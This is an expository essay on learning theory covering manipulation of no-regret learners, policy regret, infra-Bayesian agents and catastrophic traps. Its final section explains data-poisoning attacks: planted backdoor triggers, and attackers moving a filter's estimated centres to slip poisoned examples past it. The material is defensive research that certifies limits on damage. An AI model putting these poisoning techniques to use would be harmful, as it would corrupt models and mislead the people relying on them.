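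Blum and Mansour found a way to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. The learner runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each of her actions, and in each round every copy outputs a probability for each action. She chooses her own probabilities so that using them to pick a copy, and then following that copy's output, would lead to each action as often as using them to pick an action directly. Each copy then receives the round's payoffs multiplied by the probability she gave to its action. Every copy has low regret on these scaled payoffs, so she could have gained little by replacing any one action with another whenever she played it.

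This defeats the plan because a copy learns mainly from the rounds in which its own action was likely. When the learner begins to play Right against Down, the copy for Right has learned little from rounds in which the opponent played Up. It soon switches its recommendation to Mid, which has a higher payoff against Down, and the opponent starts losing 2 per round.

For $k$ actions with payoffs spanning a range of $h$, Hartline gives a bound of $2h\sqrt{(k\ln k)/n}$ on average swap regret after $n$ rounds. In this game the bound is about 0.16 after 2,000 rounds, which limits the opponent's total gain to about 650. After a million rounds, it limits his gain to about 0.015 per round, whereas he could gain 0.87 per round against Hedge.

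Low external regret alone gives some learners this protection. With two actions, the only possible replacements are to use the first throughout, to use the second throughout, or to exchange them, and the gain from exchanging them is the sum of the other two gains. Low external regret therefore implies low swap regret, so the railway cannot manipulate a no-regret commuter. Low external regret is also enough in a game where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number. It guarantees the learner about as much as she could get by playing optimally against a perfect opponent, which leaves her opponent no more than his Stackelberg value.

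### Best responses to calibrated forecasts

A learner who plays the action with the best record acts as if she forecasts the opponent's next move from how often he has played each move so far. After 1,000 rounds of Up and 500 of Down, she implicitly gives Up a probability of two thirds, so her best response is Right. During the last 900 rounds, her implicit forecast of Up falls from 91% to 50%, but the opponent never plays Up. The calibration error of these forecasts over the whole game, measured the same way as for the rain forecasts, is about 0.35.

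Foster and Vohra showed in 1997 that players who make calibrated forecasts and best respond to them have low swap regret. Suppose the learner always plays the same best response $b$ when she announces a forecast $p$. If her forecasts are calibrated, the opponent played Up with a frequency close to $p$ in the rounds when she announced $p$. So $b$ was nearly a best response to his actual play in those rounds, and switching to another action would have gained her little. This holds for every forecast that led her to play $b$, so it also holds for all her uses of $b$ together. In the game with Up and Down, her average swap regret is at most 3.1 times her calibration error, because 3.1 is the fastest rate at which the difference in expected payoff between two of her actions changes with $p$.

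If every player does this, their joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws one past round at random and privately tells each player to repeat their action from that round. The record of play is a correlated equilibrium if no player, after hearing the recommendation, would rather do something else. Hartline shows that this is equivalent to zero swap regret for every player. Zero external regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would rather commit to a fixed action before hearing the recommendation. The manipulated learner meets only this weaker condition. If the mediator told her to play Right, she would know that the opponent was playing Down, and she would choose Mid instead.

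The forecasts can protect her without being informative. Against the opponent's plan, announcing 50% in every round is perfectly calibrated. Right is a best response to 50%, and if she plays it throughout, the opponent loses 2,000 in the first half and wins 2,000 in the second, finishing with exactly his Stackelberg value. A forecaster who has learned nothing about when he will switch is much safer than one who follows the best record. This is a better argument for calibration than its use as a test of expertise. However, a randomized forecaster must hide her current draw from the opponent.

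### Slow protection and private information

The constant $C$ can be large enough to make the guarantee useless for a long time. In one of Hartline's examples, the leader earns 1 if he plays Up and the follower plays Left, and nothing otherwise. The follower earns a small amount $\varepsilon$ if she plays Right against Up, and nothing otherwise. She prefers Right whenever he might play Up, so the Stackelberg value is 0. But she loses only $\varepsilon$ by choosing Left, so if her average regret is $r$, he can earn up to $r/\varepsilon$ on average.

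With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the opponent may still earn 0.5 per round when the learner's average regret is only 0.005. To limit him to 0.1 per round, her average regret must fall to 0.001. If she uses an algorithm designed for payoffs between 0 and 1, the general bound guarantees this only after about 5.5 million rounds. She has little reason to reduce her regret faster, because the mistakes that earn him so much barely lower her own payoff.

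Private information causes a different problem. The buyer had low external regret for each of his two values and, because his only actions were buying and not buying, low swap regret for each value too. The seller still earned a third more than her Stackelberg value. The usual definition of swap regret does not include what he could have gained by behaving as if the item were worth less to him. If he had stopped buying items worth £2 to him at the same point as items worth £1, he would have bought about 71 of the £2 items at £10 instead of 160, and finished about £710 better off.

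If his regret about imitating the other value were also low, then for each value he would do about as well as he would by never buying or by acting as if he had the other value. The seller could offer a menu of these average quantities and payments in a single sale, and the buyer would choose the option meant for him. No such menu earns her more than £1 per round here. Braverman and colleagues proved that some no-regret rules for the buyer limit the seller to the revenue of the best single sale.

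Hartline notes that games with private information in general, and games with several stages in each round, need stronger conditions than vanishing swap regret. A designer therefore has to know what kind of game the learner will play before choosing which regret to control.

### Predictable or exploitable

Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-Based Algorithms*, argue that mean-based learners are more predictable than other no-regret learners but not necessarily exploitable. The mean-based property limits what a rule will do next, which an opponent can use, whereas a regret guarantee concerns how well the rule has done so far. They confirm that the learner's average external regret tends to zero in Deng and colleagues' game. They add that being predictable resembles committing to a strategy, which may not be a disadvantage, and that both sides benefit in some models of contracts and price competition.

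The argument works fairly well for that game. The learner finishes with 0, which is the most she can guarantee herself, since Right always gives her 0 and no mixture of her actions earns more against both Up and Down. The 900 she would have gained by switching to Mid was not really available, because an opponent who expected the switch would have played differently. Against a learner with low swap regret, he could get no more than about 0 per round. He could get that by playing Up throughout, which would earn her 200, or by mixing Up and Down about equally, which would earn her nothing. His 1,800 therefore left her at most about 200 worse off.

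A seller who could not manipulate the buyer would do best to charge £1, and the buyer would gain £1 on each of the 800 items worth £2. Instead he loses £3 overall, so the seller's plan costs him about £800. His external regret is tiny in both cases, so this measure does not distinguish harmless predictability from the expensive kind. Durmann and Kleber note that earlier results suggest mean-based learners do suffer internal regret, a close relative of swap regret that replaces one action at a time.

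They also show that the two properties are largely independent. Some mean-based rules have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while a version of Exp3, a relative of Hedge for learners who see only the payoff of the action they took, is both mean-based and no-regret. A learner with such limited feedback must keep trying other actions to find out how good they are, which limits how predictable she can be. Durmann and Kleber prove that her threshold $\gamma$ after $t$ rounds cannot shrink faster than in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$. This limit gives her little protection in a long game, because the opponent only needs $\gamma$ to become small.

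### The most an opponent can take

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) gives a limit on the average payoff an opponent can earn against any no-regret learner. The limit is the opponent's highest average payoff across all joint distributions of the two players' actions in which no fixed action would have improved the learner's average payoff. It can be computed with a linear program.

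In the game with Up and Down, the limit is 22/21 per round, or about 2,095 over 2,000 rounds. The opponent reaches it by playing Up in 10 rounds out of 21, with the learner playing Left whenever he plays Up and Right whenever he plays Down. She averages 1/21 per round, exactly what she would have earned by always playing Mid, so her external regret is zero.

Brown and colleagues prove that in every game some no-regret algorithm gives up this much. The algorithm follows a schedule agreed with the opponent as long as he keeps to it, and switches permanently to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if he departs from it too often. Nobody would design such an algorithm for self-protection, but its existence shows that low external regret alone does not guarantee the learner anything better.

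An opponent sometimes earns less against a mean-based learner than it could against some other no-regret learners. Some of the distributions that reach the limit require the learner to play dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does, and a mean-based learner hardly ever plays them. Brown and colleagues describe games in which no strategy earns more than the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner, although the opponent could earn more against some other no-regret learner.

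An opponent who doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to infer them from her responses, which can take longer if she is mean-based than if she has low swap regret. To see how a mean-based learner responds to a new strategy, he must play it until it outweighs her whole past record. If each test doubles the length of the game, twenty tests take about a million rounds. Brown and colleagues show that, in one family of games, finding the best commitment takes exponentially many rounds in the number of the opponent's actions against a certain mean-based learner, but only polynomially many against any learner with low swap regret. A learner with low swap regret responds to his current strategy sooner, so he learns her preferences faster, but he can get no more than the Stackelberg value against her.

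### When the protected learner should lead

Low swap regret limits the opponent's gains but doesn't maximize the learner's. Suppose the railway and the commuter both use no-swap-regret rules. In the only correlated equilibrium of their game, the railway checks on a quarter of days and the commuter independently rides free on a quarter of days. This costs the railway £1 a day on average, £0.75 more than if it had committed to checking slightly more often.

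Brown and colleagues proved that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium, at least one of two no-swap-regret players could do substantially better by switching to the best commitment. In a pure Nash equilibrium, each player chooses a single action without randomizing, and neither gains by changing alone. "Almost every" excludes games whose payoffs satisfy special equations, such as zero-sum games, where commitment brings no advantage. They also found games in which a player facing a no-swap-regret opponent never does worse, and may do better, by using a rule that guarantees only low external regret.

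These results assume that the opponent keeps using his learning rule. The railway can save its £0.75 a day because the commuter will adapt to whatever it does. If he started planning around its commitment, the comparison would no longer apply. A learner who knows only her own payoffs, and nothing about her opponent, cannot tell whether she should lead. For her, low swap regret is a sensible default in games without private information or several stages, because it implies low external regret and also keeps the opponent from earning much more than he could by committing openly.

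## An agent whose environment predicts its policy

External regret and swap regret both compare the learner's actions with alternatives while holding the opponent's moves fixed. But an opponent who reacts to the learner or predicts her rule would have responded differently to those alternatives, so the learner can keep both kinds of regret low and still earn far less than she could have.

### An opponent who imitates

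In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Suppose the learner plays 100 rounds against an opponent who cooperates in the first round and then always repeats the learner's previous move.

| Her policy | She earns | Best fixed action against the moves he made | External regret |
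|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | defect, 500 | 200 |
| Always defect | 104 | defect, 104 | 0 |

If she always cooperates, she earns within 2 of the maximum possible against this opponent, but her external regret is 200. She would have no external regret if she always defected, but she would earn about a third as much.

Every no-regret learner ends up near the second row. Whatever the other player does, each time the learner cooperates she earns at least 1 less than she would have by defecting, so she can cooperate in only a vanishing fraction of rounds. Requiring low swap regret doesn't change this, because low swap regret implies low external regret.

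*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* points out that a learner can lower her regret either by doing well or by making her comparators do badly. Here she does the latter, because her defections provoke her opponent's, and cooperating against those defections would have earned nothing.

### Policy regret

Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed policy regret in that paper as a replacement. Let $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the loss in round $t$, which may depend on everything the learner has done so far. If she plays $X_1,\dots,X_T$, her policy regret against fixed actions is

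$$E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big]-\min_y\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

The second term is the loss she would have suffered by playing $y$ from the start, including the opponent's reactions to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, always defecting has a policy regret of 196, and always cooperating has none.

No learner can guarantee that her average policy regret vanishes against an adversary with unlimited memory. The adversary works out which action her rule is most likely to play first. If she plays that action in the first round, he gives her a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever she does. Otherwise he gives her no loss. With two actions, she starts with the one he picked with probability at least one half, so her expected loss over $T$ rounds is at least $(T-1)/2$. Always playing the other action would have given her no loss. Her external regret is zero, because in any given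 round all her actions have the same loss.

The result is better if the loss depends only on her current action and the $m$ before it. The imitator, for example, has $m=1$. She can then play in blocks of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau>m$, repeating one action throughout each block and reporting the block's average loss to an ordinary no-regret algorithm as if it were a single round. Only the first $m$ rounds of a block still reflect what she did before it. If the algorithm's ordinary regret after $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, her policy regret is at most

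$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

With blocks of 47 rounds against the imitator, cooperating for a whole block earns at least 2.94 per round and defecting for a whole block earns at most 1.09, so the algorithm soon learns to cooperate. But the blocks slow learning, and the bound on policy regret for Exp3 grows like $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$. With two actions, losses between 0 and 1 and a memory of one round, the bound is about 0.043 per round after a million rounds.

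*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low external regret. It need not, because a learner who always cooperates with the imitator has no policy regret but an external regret of 2 per round. A designer who expects the environment to react therefore has to choose between the two guarantees.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

An opponent who has read the learner's program can react to moves the learner has not yet made. To describe this opponent completely, the learner would need a hypothesis about someone who is modelling it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives two reasons why an agent cannot have a complete model of its world. The world is bigger than the agent, and it contains the agent, which could consult the model and do the opposite of what the model predicts. Such an agent is always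 misspecified, so guarantees that assume one of its hypotheses is true do not apply.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which replaces complete hypotheses with partial ones. A partial hypothesis is a set of probability distributions with no probabilities assigned to them. Its proponents call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty, and the agent responds by assuming the worst distribution in the set. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) traces such sets to the philosopher Isaac Levi, who called them credal sets, and to Peter Walley's general theory of imprecise probability.

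Suppose Ann runs a market stall and must decide tonight what to stock. Ice cream earns £10 on a dry day and nothing on a wet one, while newspapers earn £6 on a dry day and £5 on a wet one. Her hypothesis contains two distributions, one with a 20% chance of rain and the other with 60%.

| | Ice cream | Newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of rain | £8.00 | £5.80 |
| 60% chance of rain | £4.00 | £5.40 |
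| Average of the two | £6.00 | £5.60 |
| Worst of the two | £4.00 | £5.40 |

A Bayesian who gave the two distributions equal weight would stock ice cream, but an infra-Bayesian stocks newspapers because they guarantee an expected £5.40 under either distribution. Adding every chance of rain between 20% and 60% would not change the infra-Bayesian's choice, since the worst case is always at one end of that range. The theory therefore uses convex sets, which contain all mixtures of their members.

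Proponents personify the worst case as Murphy, a malevolent deity who knows the agent's whole policy from the beginning. The true hypothesis limits what Murphy can do, and the agent has to learn those limits. He may plan ahead, for example by sending dry days to teach Ann a lesson that will lead to larger losses later.

An agent like this doesn't have a single price for each bet. Ann would pay at most £0.20 for a bet that pays £1 if it rains, and would sell it for no less than £0.60. Between those prices, she declines to trade. A reader of *a very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* asked whether a bookmaker could make a Dutch book against such an agent, and its author thought not, partly because the agent may refuse both sides of a bet. If the bets are all placed at one time, no package of bets that Ann accepts can lose for certain, because each has an expected value of at least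 zero under every distribution in her set.

Learning requires more care, because it can make Ann abandon a plan on news that the plan already allowed for. Suppose she will hear tonight whether the market opens tomorrow, and earns nothing if it doesn't. Newspapers now earn a flat £5 and ice cream pays as before. Under one distribution, the market opens with probability 0.9, and an open day is dry with probability 0.4. Under the other, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.9. Before the news, a plan to stock ice cream guarantees her an expected £2.70, and a plan to stock newspapers guarantees £1.50. If she hears that the market will open and conditionalizes each distribution separately, ice cream guarantees an expected £4 and newspapers guarantee £5, so she switches to newspapers.

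*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the update rule that prevents this. The rule keeps each distribution's weight on what happened (here 0.9 and 0.3) and adds a constant for the value of the branches that did not happen (here zero). Ice cream still ranks higher, so Ann keeps her plan. If the set has only one member, the rule is ordinary conditionalization.

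### A regret bound for partial hypotheses

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, by Appel and Kosoy, proves general bounds for learners with partial hypotheses. In each round the agent takes an action $a$, sees an outcome $o$ and receives a known reward $r(a,o)$ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis $M$ assigns a set $M(a)$ of distributions over outcomes to every action. Nature may pick any distribution from the set, and may pick a new one each round in response to everything that has happened. The most that $M$ guarantees per round is

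$$V_M=\max_a\min_{\mu\in M(a)}E_{o\sim\mu}[r(a,o)].$$

The agent's regret against $M$ is

$$\max_{\theta}\Big(T\,V_M-E_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(a_t,o_t)\Big]\Big),$$

where $\theta$ ranges over all the ways nature could behave that $M$ allows. Since nature may use a different distribution for each action, the agent gains nothing here by hiding a coin flip.

This is a lenient standard. The 2026 paper on robust bandits uses the same one and calls it easier than competing with the best hypothesis in hindsight. If it rains on 20% of days, Ann earns £5.80 a day from newspapers, more than the guaranteed £5.40, so her regret is negative even though ice cream would have earned her £8 a day. Appel and Kosoy chose the standard because, in some problems with several stages per round, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of stages.

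Several hypotheses can be true at once, which makes the standard stricter. If Ann's list also contains the true hypothesis "the chance of rain is at most 20%", it guarantees her £8, and low regret against it requires her to switch to ice cream. An agent with low regret against every hypothesis on its list earns at least about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees.

The main theorem bounds the regret against every hypothesis on the list by

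$$2T\,d(\varepsilon)+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

The agent acts on forecasts that it revises each round. Their total inaccuracy is at most $\beta$ and their total over-optimism about rewards is at most $\alpha$, though each bound may fail with probability $\delta$. The function $d(\varepsilon)$, a version of the decision-estimation coefficient, measures roughly how much reward the agent must lose per round while hypotheses within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its forecasts remain possible. If $d$ shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, regret over $T$ rounds can grow about as slowly as $\sqrt T$. If $d$ shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can keep regret below $T^q$ for any $q<1$.

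Over-optimism needs its own term because partial hypotheses permit it. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, an action's reward is at least 0.7. If the reward is actually 0.8, repeated forecasts of 0.9 are consistent with the hypothesis but too high.

The forecasts come from an imaginary prediction market, an idea Appel and Kosoy took partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who reliably profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts are far from the hypothesis's set. Another bettor, the pessimist, profits when the market overestimates rewards. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens, and no bettor's wealth can exceed that total.

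The pessimist's bound takes only a few lines. He starts with about half of the wealth, so he can at most double it. If $g_t$ is the forecast reward minus the actual one, his wealth grows each round by the factor $1+\eta g_t$. For small $\eta$ the logarithm of this factor is at least $\eta g_t-\eta^2$, so

$$\eta\sum_t g_t-\eta^2T\le\ln 2,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \sum_t g_t\le\frac{\ln 2}{\eta}+\eta T.$$

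With the best choice of $\eta$, this is $2\sqrt{T\ln 2}$, which is Hedge's simple bound for two experts. Over 10,000 rounds, the market can overestimate rewards by at most 167 in total, or 0.017 per round, plus an allowance for chance.

Demski had hoped for a link like this. Although the bettors are all inside the agent, the limit on their profits also limits how much reward the agent can lose.

For problems with several stages and finitely many states, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret bound that grows like $\sqrt T$ in the number of episodes, while the best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. The new bound depends more heavily on the number of states, so it is better only over long runs. Appel and Kosoy don't claim that their algorithm is computationally efficient.

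### The 2026 experiments

Aryal and colleagues built what they call the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning. It handles small problems in which only what the agent has learned carries over from one round to the next.

One of the tests is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has read the agent's policy. A transparent box holds $1. An opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability $q$, taking only the opaque box earns $10q$ dollars on average and taking both earns $11-10q$, so taking only the opaque box is better when $q$ is above 0.55. At $q=0.9$, it earns an average of $9 instead of $2. In the simulations, the agent consistently chose the better policy.

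A learner with low external regret would take both boxes, since the second box adds $1 whatever the prediction was. This is the same mistake as defecting against the imitator. Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the test shows that the agent evaluates whole policies correctly, but not whether it could discover that something is predicting it. They also note that evidential decision theory, which treats one's choice as evidence about the prediction, recommends taking one box here too.

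The non-technical introduction sketches how an agent might learn this. The agent's hypotheses would include one in which all its losses disappear forever if it takes only the opaque box and finds it empty. To avoid that, Murphy fills the box whenever the agent is going to take it alone. The author admits that this feels "kind of hacky".

In a second test, an unknown mechanism resets the chances of reward on two arms every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret against someone who knew the chances is at most 0.3 per round, compared with up to 0.5 for a Bayesian agent whose prior makes it pull the first arm. This is weak evidence against Bayesian agents, because the Bayesian baselines were certain of one extreme combination of chances.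 Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

The third test is more substantial and has two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may also be risky, in which case the better arm has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents do, and either pick the action with the highest expected reward ("greedy") or use Thompson sampling.

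| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 125 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 610 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595 | 950 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
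| 1% | greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior in risky worlds, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But the prior has to be very wrong for this second gap to appear. The regret figures imply a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, which lowers the better arm's expected reward by 10 in a risky world. A greedy Bayesian who knows which arm is better therefore avoids it once the probability of a risky world exceeds 4%, so a prior of 5% would have made the Bayesian cautious from the start.

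In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent pulls the worse arm almost every time and has about a hundred times the greedy Bayesian's median regret. The median leaves out the rare risky world, in which the Bayesian loses about 600. If one world in a hundred is risky, that adds about 6 to the Bayesian's average regret, which is still much less than the infra-Bayesian agent's 40. Accepting regret several times the expected loss from risky worlds makes sense only if nobody can say how likely those worlds are. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and add that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

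### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An agent that loses 1,000 in this test can switch arms and carry on. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a harsher case with two possible environments. In one, choosing A in the first round leads to Heaven, where the loss in every later round is the smallest possible, and choosing B leads to Hell, where it is the largest possible. In the other, these outcomes are reversed.

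If a policy chooses A with probability $p$, and the loss per round is 1 higher in Hell than in Heaven, the policy's regret over $T$ later rounds is $(1-p)T$ in the first environment and $pT$ in the second. These add up to $T$, so in at least one environment the regret is $T/2$ or more. Arora et al. used the same trap in their impossibility proof.

Partial hypotheses don't remove the problem, because a complete description of an environment is also a partial hypothesis, a set with one member. Ann could merge the two environments into one hypothesis that allows either. A coin flip between A and B would then give her no regret, but only because the merged hypothesis guarantees no more than an even chance of Heaven.

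The positive theorems therefore have to exclude traps. Bounding the adversary's memory does this, because the adversary then cannot punish a first move forever. The post reports a similar theorem for infra-Bayesian learners in worlds with finitely many hidden states, which requires that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other, whatever Murphy does. Its author calls traps a big open question for the whole mathematical theory of agency, since death is one, but treats them as a separate problem that infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to solve. That is a fair defence against rival theories with the same gap, but a weaker reason to trust the theory where safety matters, since irreversible mistakes are often the ones people fear most.

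Another answer is to let the agent ask for help. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a regret bound without excluding traps by letting the agent occasionally hand a decision to an outside advisor. To choose between Heaven and Hell, the agent needs only one decision from an advisor who knows the environment. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, also limit how often the agent may consult a mentor. They define each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent maximizes the product of the payoffs instead of their sum. A payoff of 0.99 in every round gives a high average, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe through 100 rounds is only 37%. Both approaches need an advisor who can already recognize the traps.

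### When the world is kinder than the hypothesis

A subtler problem with pessimism is that it permits waste in benign environments. If the only true hypothesis on Ann's list guarantees £5.40 a day, and newspapers bring in £6 a day in a dry month, she could waste £0.60 every day and still have no regret.

The two introductory posts make this precise with a sequence of digits. The $n$th digit is 0 if some square number greater than 1 divides $n$, and 1 otherwise, so every fourth digit is 0. No finite-state machine produces the whole sequence, so an ordinary learner whose hypotheses are all such machines could have low regret against each of them and still guess every digit wrong. An infra-Bayesian learner can include the partial hypothesis "every fourth digit is 0, and the rest could be anything", and low regret against it ensures that she gets at least a quarter of the digits right. These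 need not be the digits that the hypothesis predicts. If she always guessed 1, she would be right about 61% of the time but wrong on every fourth digit.

The longer post concludes that, after enough unexplained good luck, an agent's regret bound no longer prevents it from touching a hot stove, even if it has learned that the stove burns its hand. A reply to the post accepts that the bound allows this, but argues that a natural algorithm would touch the stove only if doing so might help under some plausible hypothesis. Kosoy also sees nothing wrong with missing the fourth digits, because the agent's overall success is what counts, and a wrong guess could make other digits easier to predict.

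Adding hypotheses can reduce the waste, as "the chance of rain is at most 20%" did for Ann. One proposal is to add a hypothesis for every level of average loss from events the agent cannot explain, so that ordinary good luck no longer surprises it. The post's author doubts that this works, because an average must be taken over some time frame. If good and bad spells keep getting longer, they eventually falsify every hypothesis with a fixed time frame, and the agent loses its protection again.

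## Poisoned training data

In the repeated games of the earlier sections, the regret bound counted the same rounds in which the learner incurred its losses. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training examples, and the learner trains on everything it receives. The harm comes later, when people use the trained model on new inputs, which the regret bound doesn't count.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat this as a game between a learner and an attacker:

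1. Nature draws $n$ clean examples from a fixed distribution.
2. The attacker adds $\epsilon n$ examples of his own. He knows the clean examples and the training algorithm, but he cannot change or remove anything.
3. The learner trains on the combined data and then has to deal with new inputs from the clean distribution.

This gives the attacker a lot of knowledge. Steinhardt and colleagues reply that relying on secrecy is poor security practice and that a determined attacker can often work out the details anyway.

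Some attackers want to raise the error rate on all inputs, as in the attack that made SpamBayes useless. Others want to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a word the attacker chose. Tests on ordinary inputs reveal a higher error rate but usually miss a backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger.

### A certificate from a regret bound

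A defence that withstands known attacks may still fail against a stronger one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore looked for an upper limit on the damage from any attack meant to raise the model's overall error. Their learner filters out outliers, then chooses the model with the smallest total loss on the remaining examples.

Suppose a website estimates a restaurant's quality by averaging review scores between 0 and 1, and measures its loss by squared error. All 100 honest reviews give the restaurant 0. Its owner adds 25 fake reviews, so $\epsilon=0.25$. If the filter accepts every score, the owner can raise the estimate to 0.2 by giving 1 each time, and the loss on an honest review is then 0.04. If the filter rejects scores above 0.5, he can raise the estimate only to 0.1, and the loss is 0.01.

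The best attack is obvious here, but it rarely is for a classifier with thousands of features. For any model $\theta$, let $\mathcal F$ be the set of examples that the filter accepts, and define

$$U(\theta)=\text{average clean loss of }\theta+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

Let $M$ be the largest training loss, per clean example, that any attack can force on the learner. $U(\theta)$ is at least $M$ for every $\theta$, so finding a model with a small $U$ proves that no attack does much damage. For the restaurant without a filter, $U(0.2)=0.04+0.25\times0.64=0.20$, which is five times the true damage because $U$ also includes the website's errors on the fake reviews.

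To find a model with a small $U$, the designer simulates a repeated game of $\epsilon n$ rounds. In each round, a simulated attacker adds the accepted example on which the current model has the largest loss, and a simulated learner updates the model with a no-regret algorithm. The lowest value of $U$ reached in the game is a certificate, $U^*$. The examples that the attacker added form an attack. Let $A$ be the training loss, again per clean example, that a real learner would suffer under this attack.

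1. In each round, the simulated learner's loss is its average clean loss plus $\epsilon$ times its loss on the new example. Since that example is the worst one the filter accepts, the round's loss equals $U$ for the current model, which is at least $U^*$.
2. The best fixed model in hindsight has an average loss of exactly $A$. The attacker added $\epsilon n$ examples with a total weight of $\epsilon$, so each has a weight of $1/n$, the same as a clean example.
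3. Average regret is the difference between these two averages. Therefore

$$U^*-A\ \le\ \frac{\text{Regret}(\epsilon n)}{\epsilon n}.$$

The true worst case $M$ lies between $A$ and $U^*$. If the average regret is 0.01, no attack can raise the training loss more than 0.01 above what the simulated attack achieves. With a suitable step size, the algorithm's average regret falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\epsilon n}$, so the gap between $A$ and $U^*$ shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows.

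Only the learner simulated at the design stage needs low regret, so the website never has to run a no-regret algorithm. The proof also requires a convex loss, which excludes neural networks, because an attacker might steer their training into a bad local minimum. The filter must be fixed in advance so that poisoned examples cannot change it. To extend the result from training loss to errors on new inputs, Steinhardt and colleagues also assume that the dataset is large and that the filter removes little of value from the clean data.

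They applied the method to linear classifiers. The filter measured how far each example lay from the centre of its class. One version used the true centres, which no real filter could do, and the other estimated them from the poisoned data.

| Data | Centres | Poisoned examples per 100 clean | Error before | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | true | 30 | 1% | at most 4% |
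| Photos of dogs and fish | true | 30 | 1% | at most 4% |
| IMDB reviews | true | 3 | 12% | 23% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | estimated | 30 | 1% | 40% |
| Photos of dogs and fish | estimated | 30 | 1% | 22% |

With the true centres, the certified limits were 7% for the digits and 10% for the photos, so no undiscovered attack could do much worse. The reviews were much easier to attack because they contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive. An attacker can use these words to do damage while still passing the filter.

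Estimating the centres is dangerous because the attacker can move them. Suppose the website rejects scores more than 0.5 from the average of all the reviews it receives. Then 25 fake reviews of 0.625 raise the average to 0.125 and pass, because they are exactly 0.5 away from it. With 100 fake reviews, the owner could give a score of 1 in each.

### Learners that train on a stream

Many filters keep learning as new data arrive. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studies a linear classifier that updates by gradient descent after every example. The attacker tries to raise the learner's total loss on the clean examples in the stream, whereas ordinary regret would also count its losses on the attacker's examples.

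They prove that an attacker who adds one example for every ten clean ones can do far more damage in some tasks than in others. In the easy task, each input is 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. The attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. In the hard task, there are 10,000 features, and each clean example involves only one of them. With probability above 99%, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples, because each clean example teaches the learner about a single feature, while a poisoned one can mislead it slightly about many.

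Wang and colleagues also considered an attacker who chooses the inputs while an honest annotator supplies the labels. Each update adds a positive multiple of $yx$ to the weights, where $x$ is the list of features and $y$ is the label, 1 or −1. In the easy task, every correctly labelled example has $yx=1$, so the weight can only rise and the attacker can never make it negative. More generally, if all the values of $yx$ that the attacker can produce lie in a convex set containing no vector that points from the initial weights towards the ones he wants, he cannot reach those weights with any number of examples.

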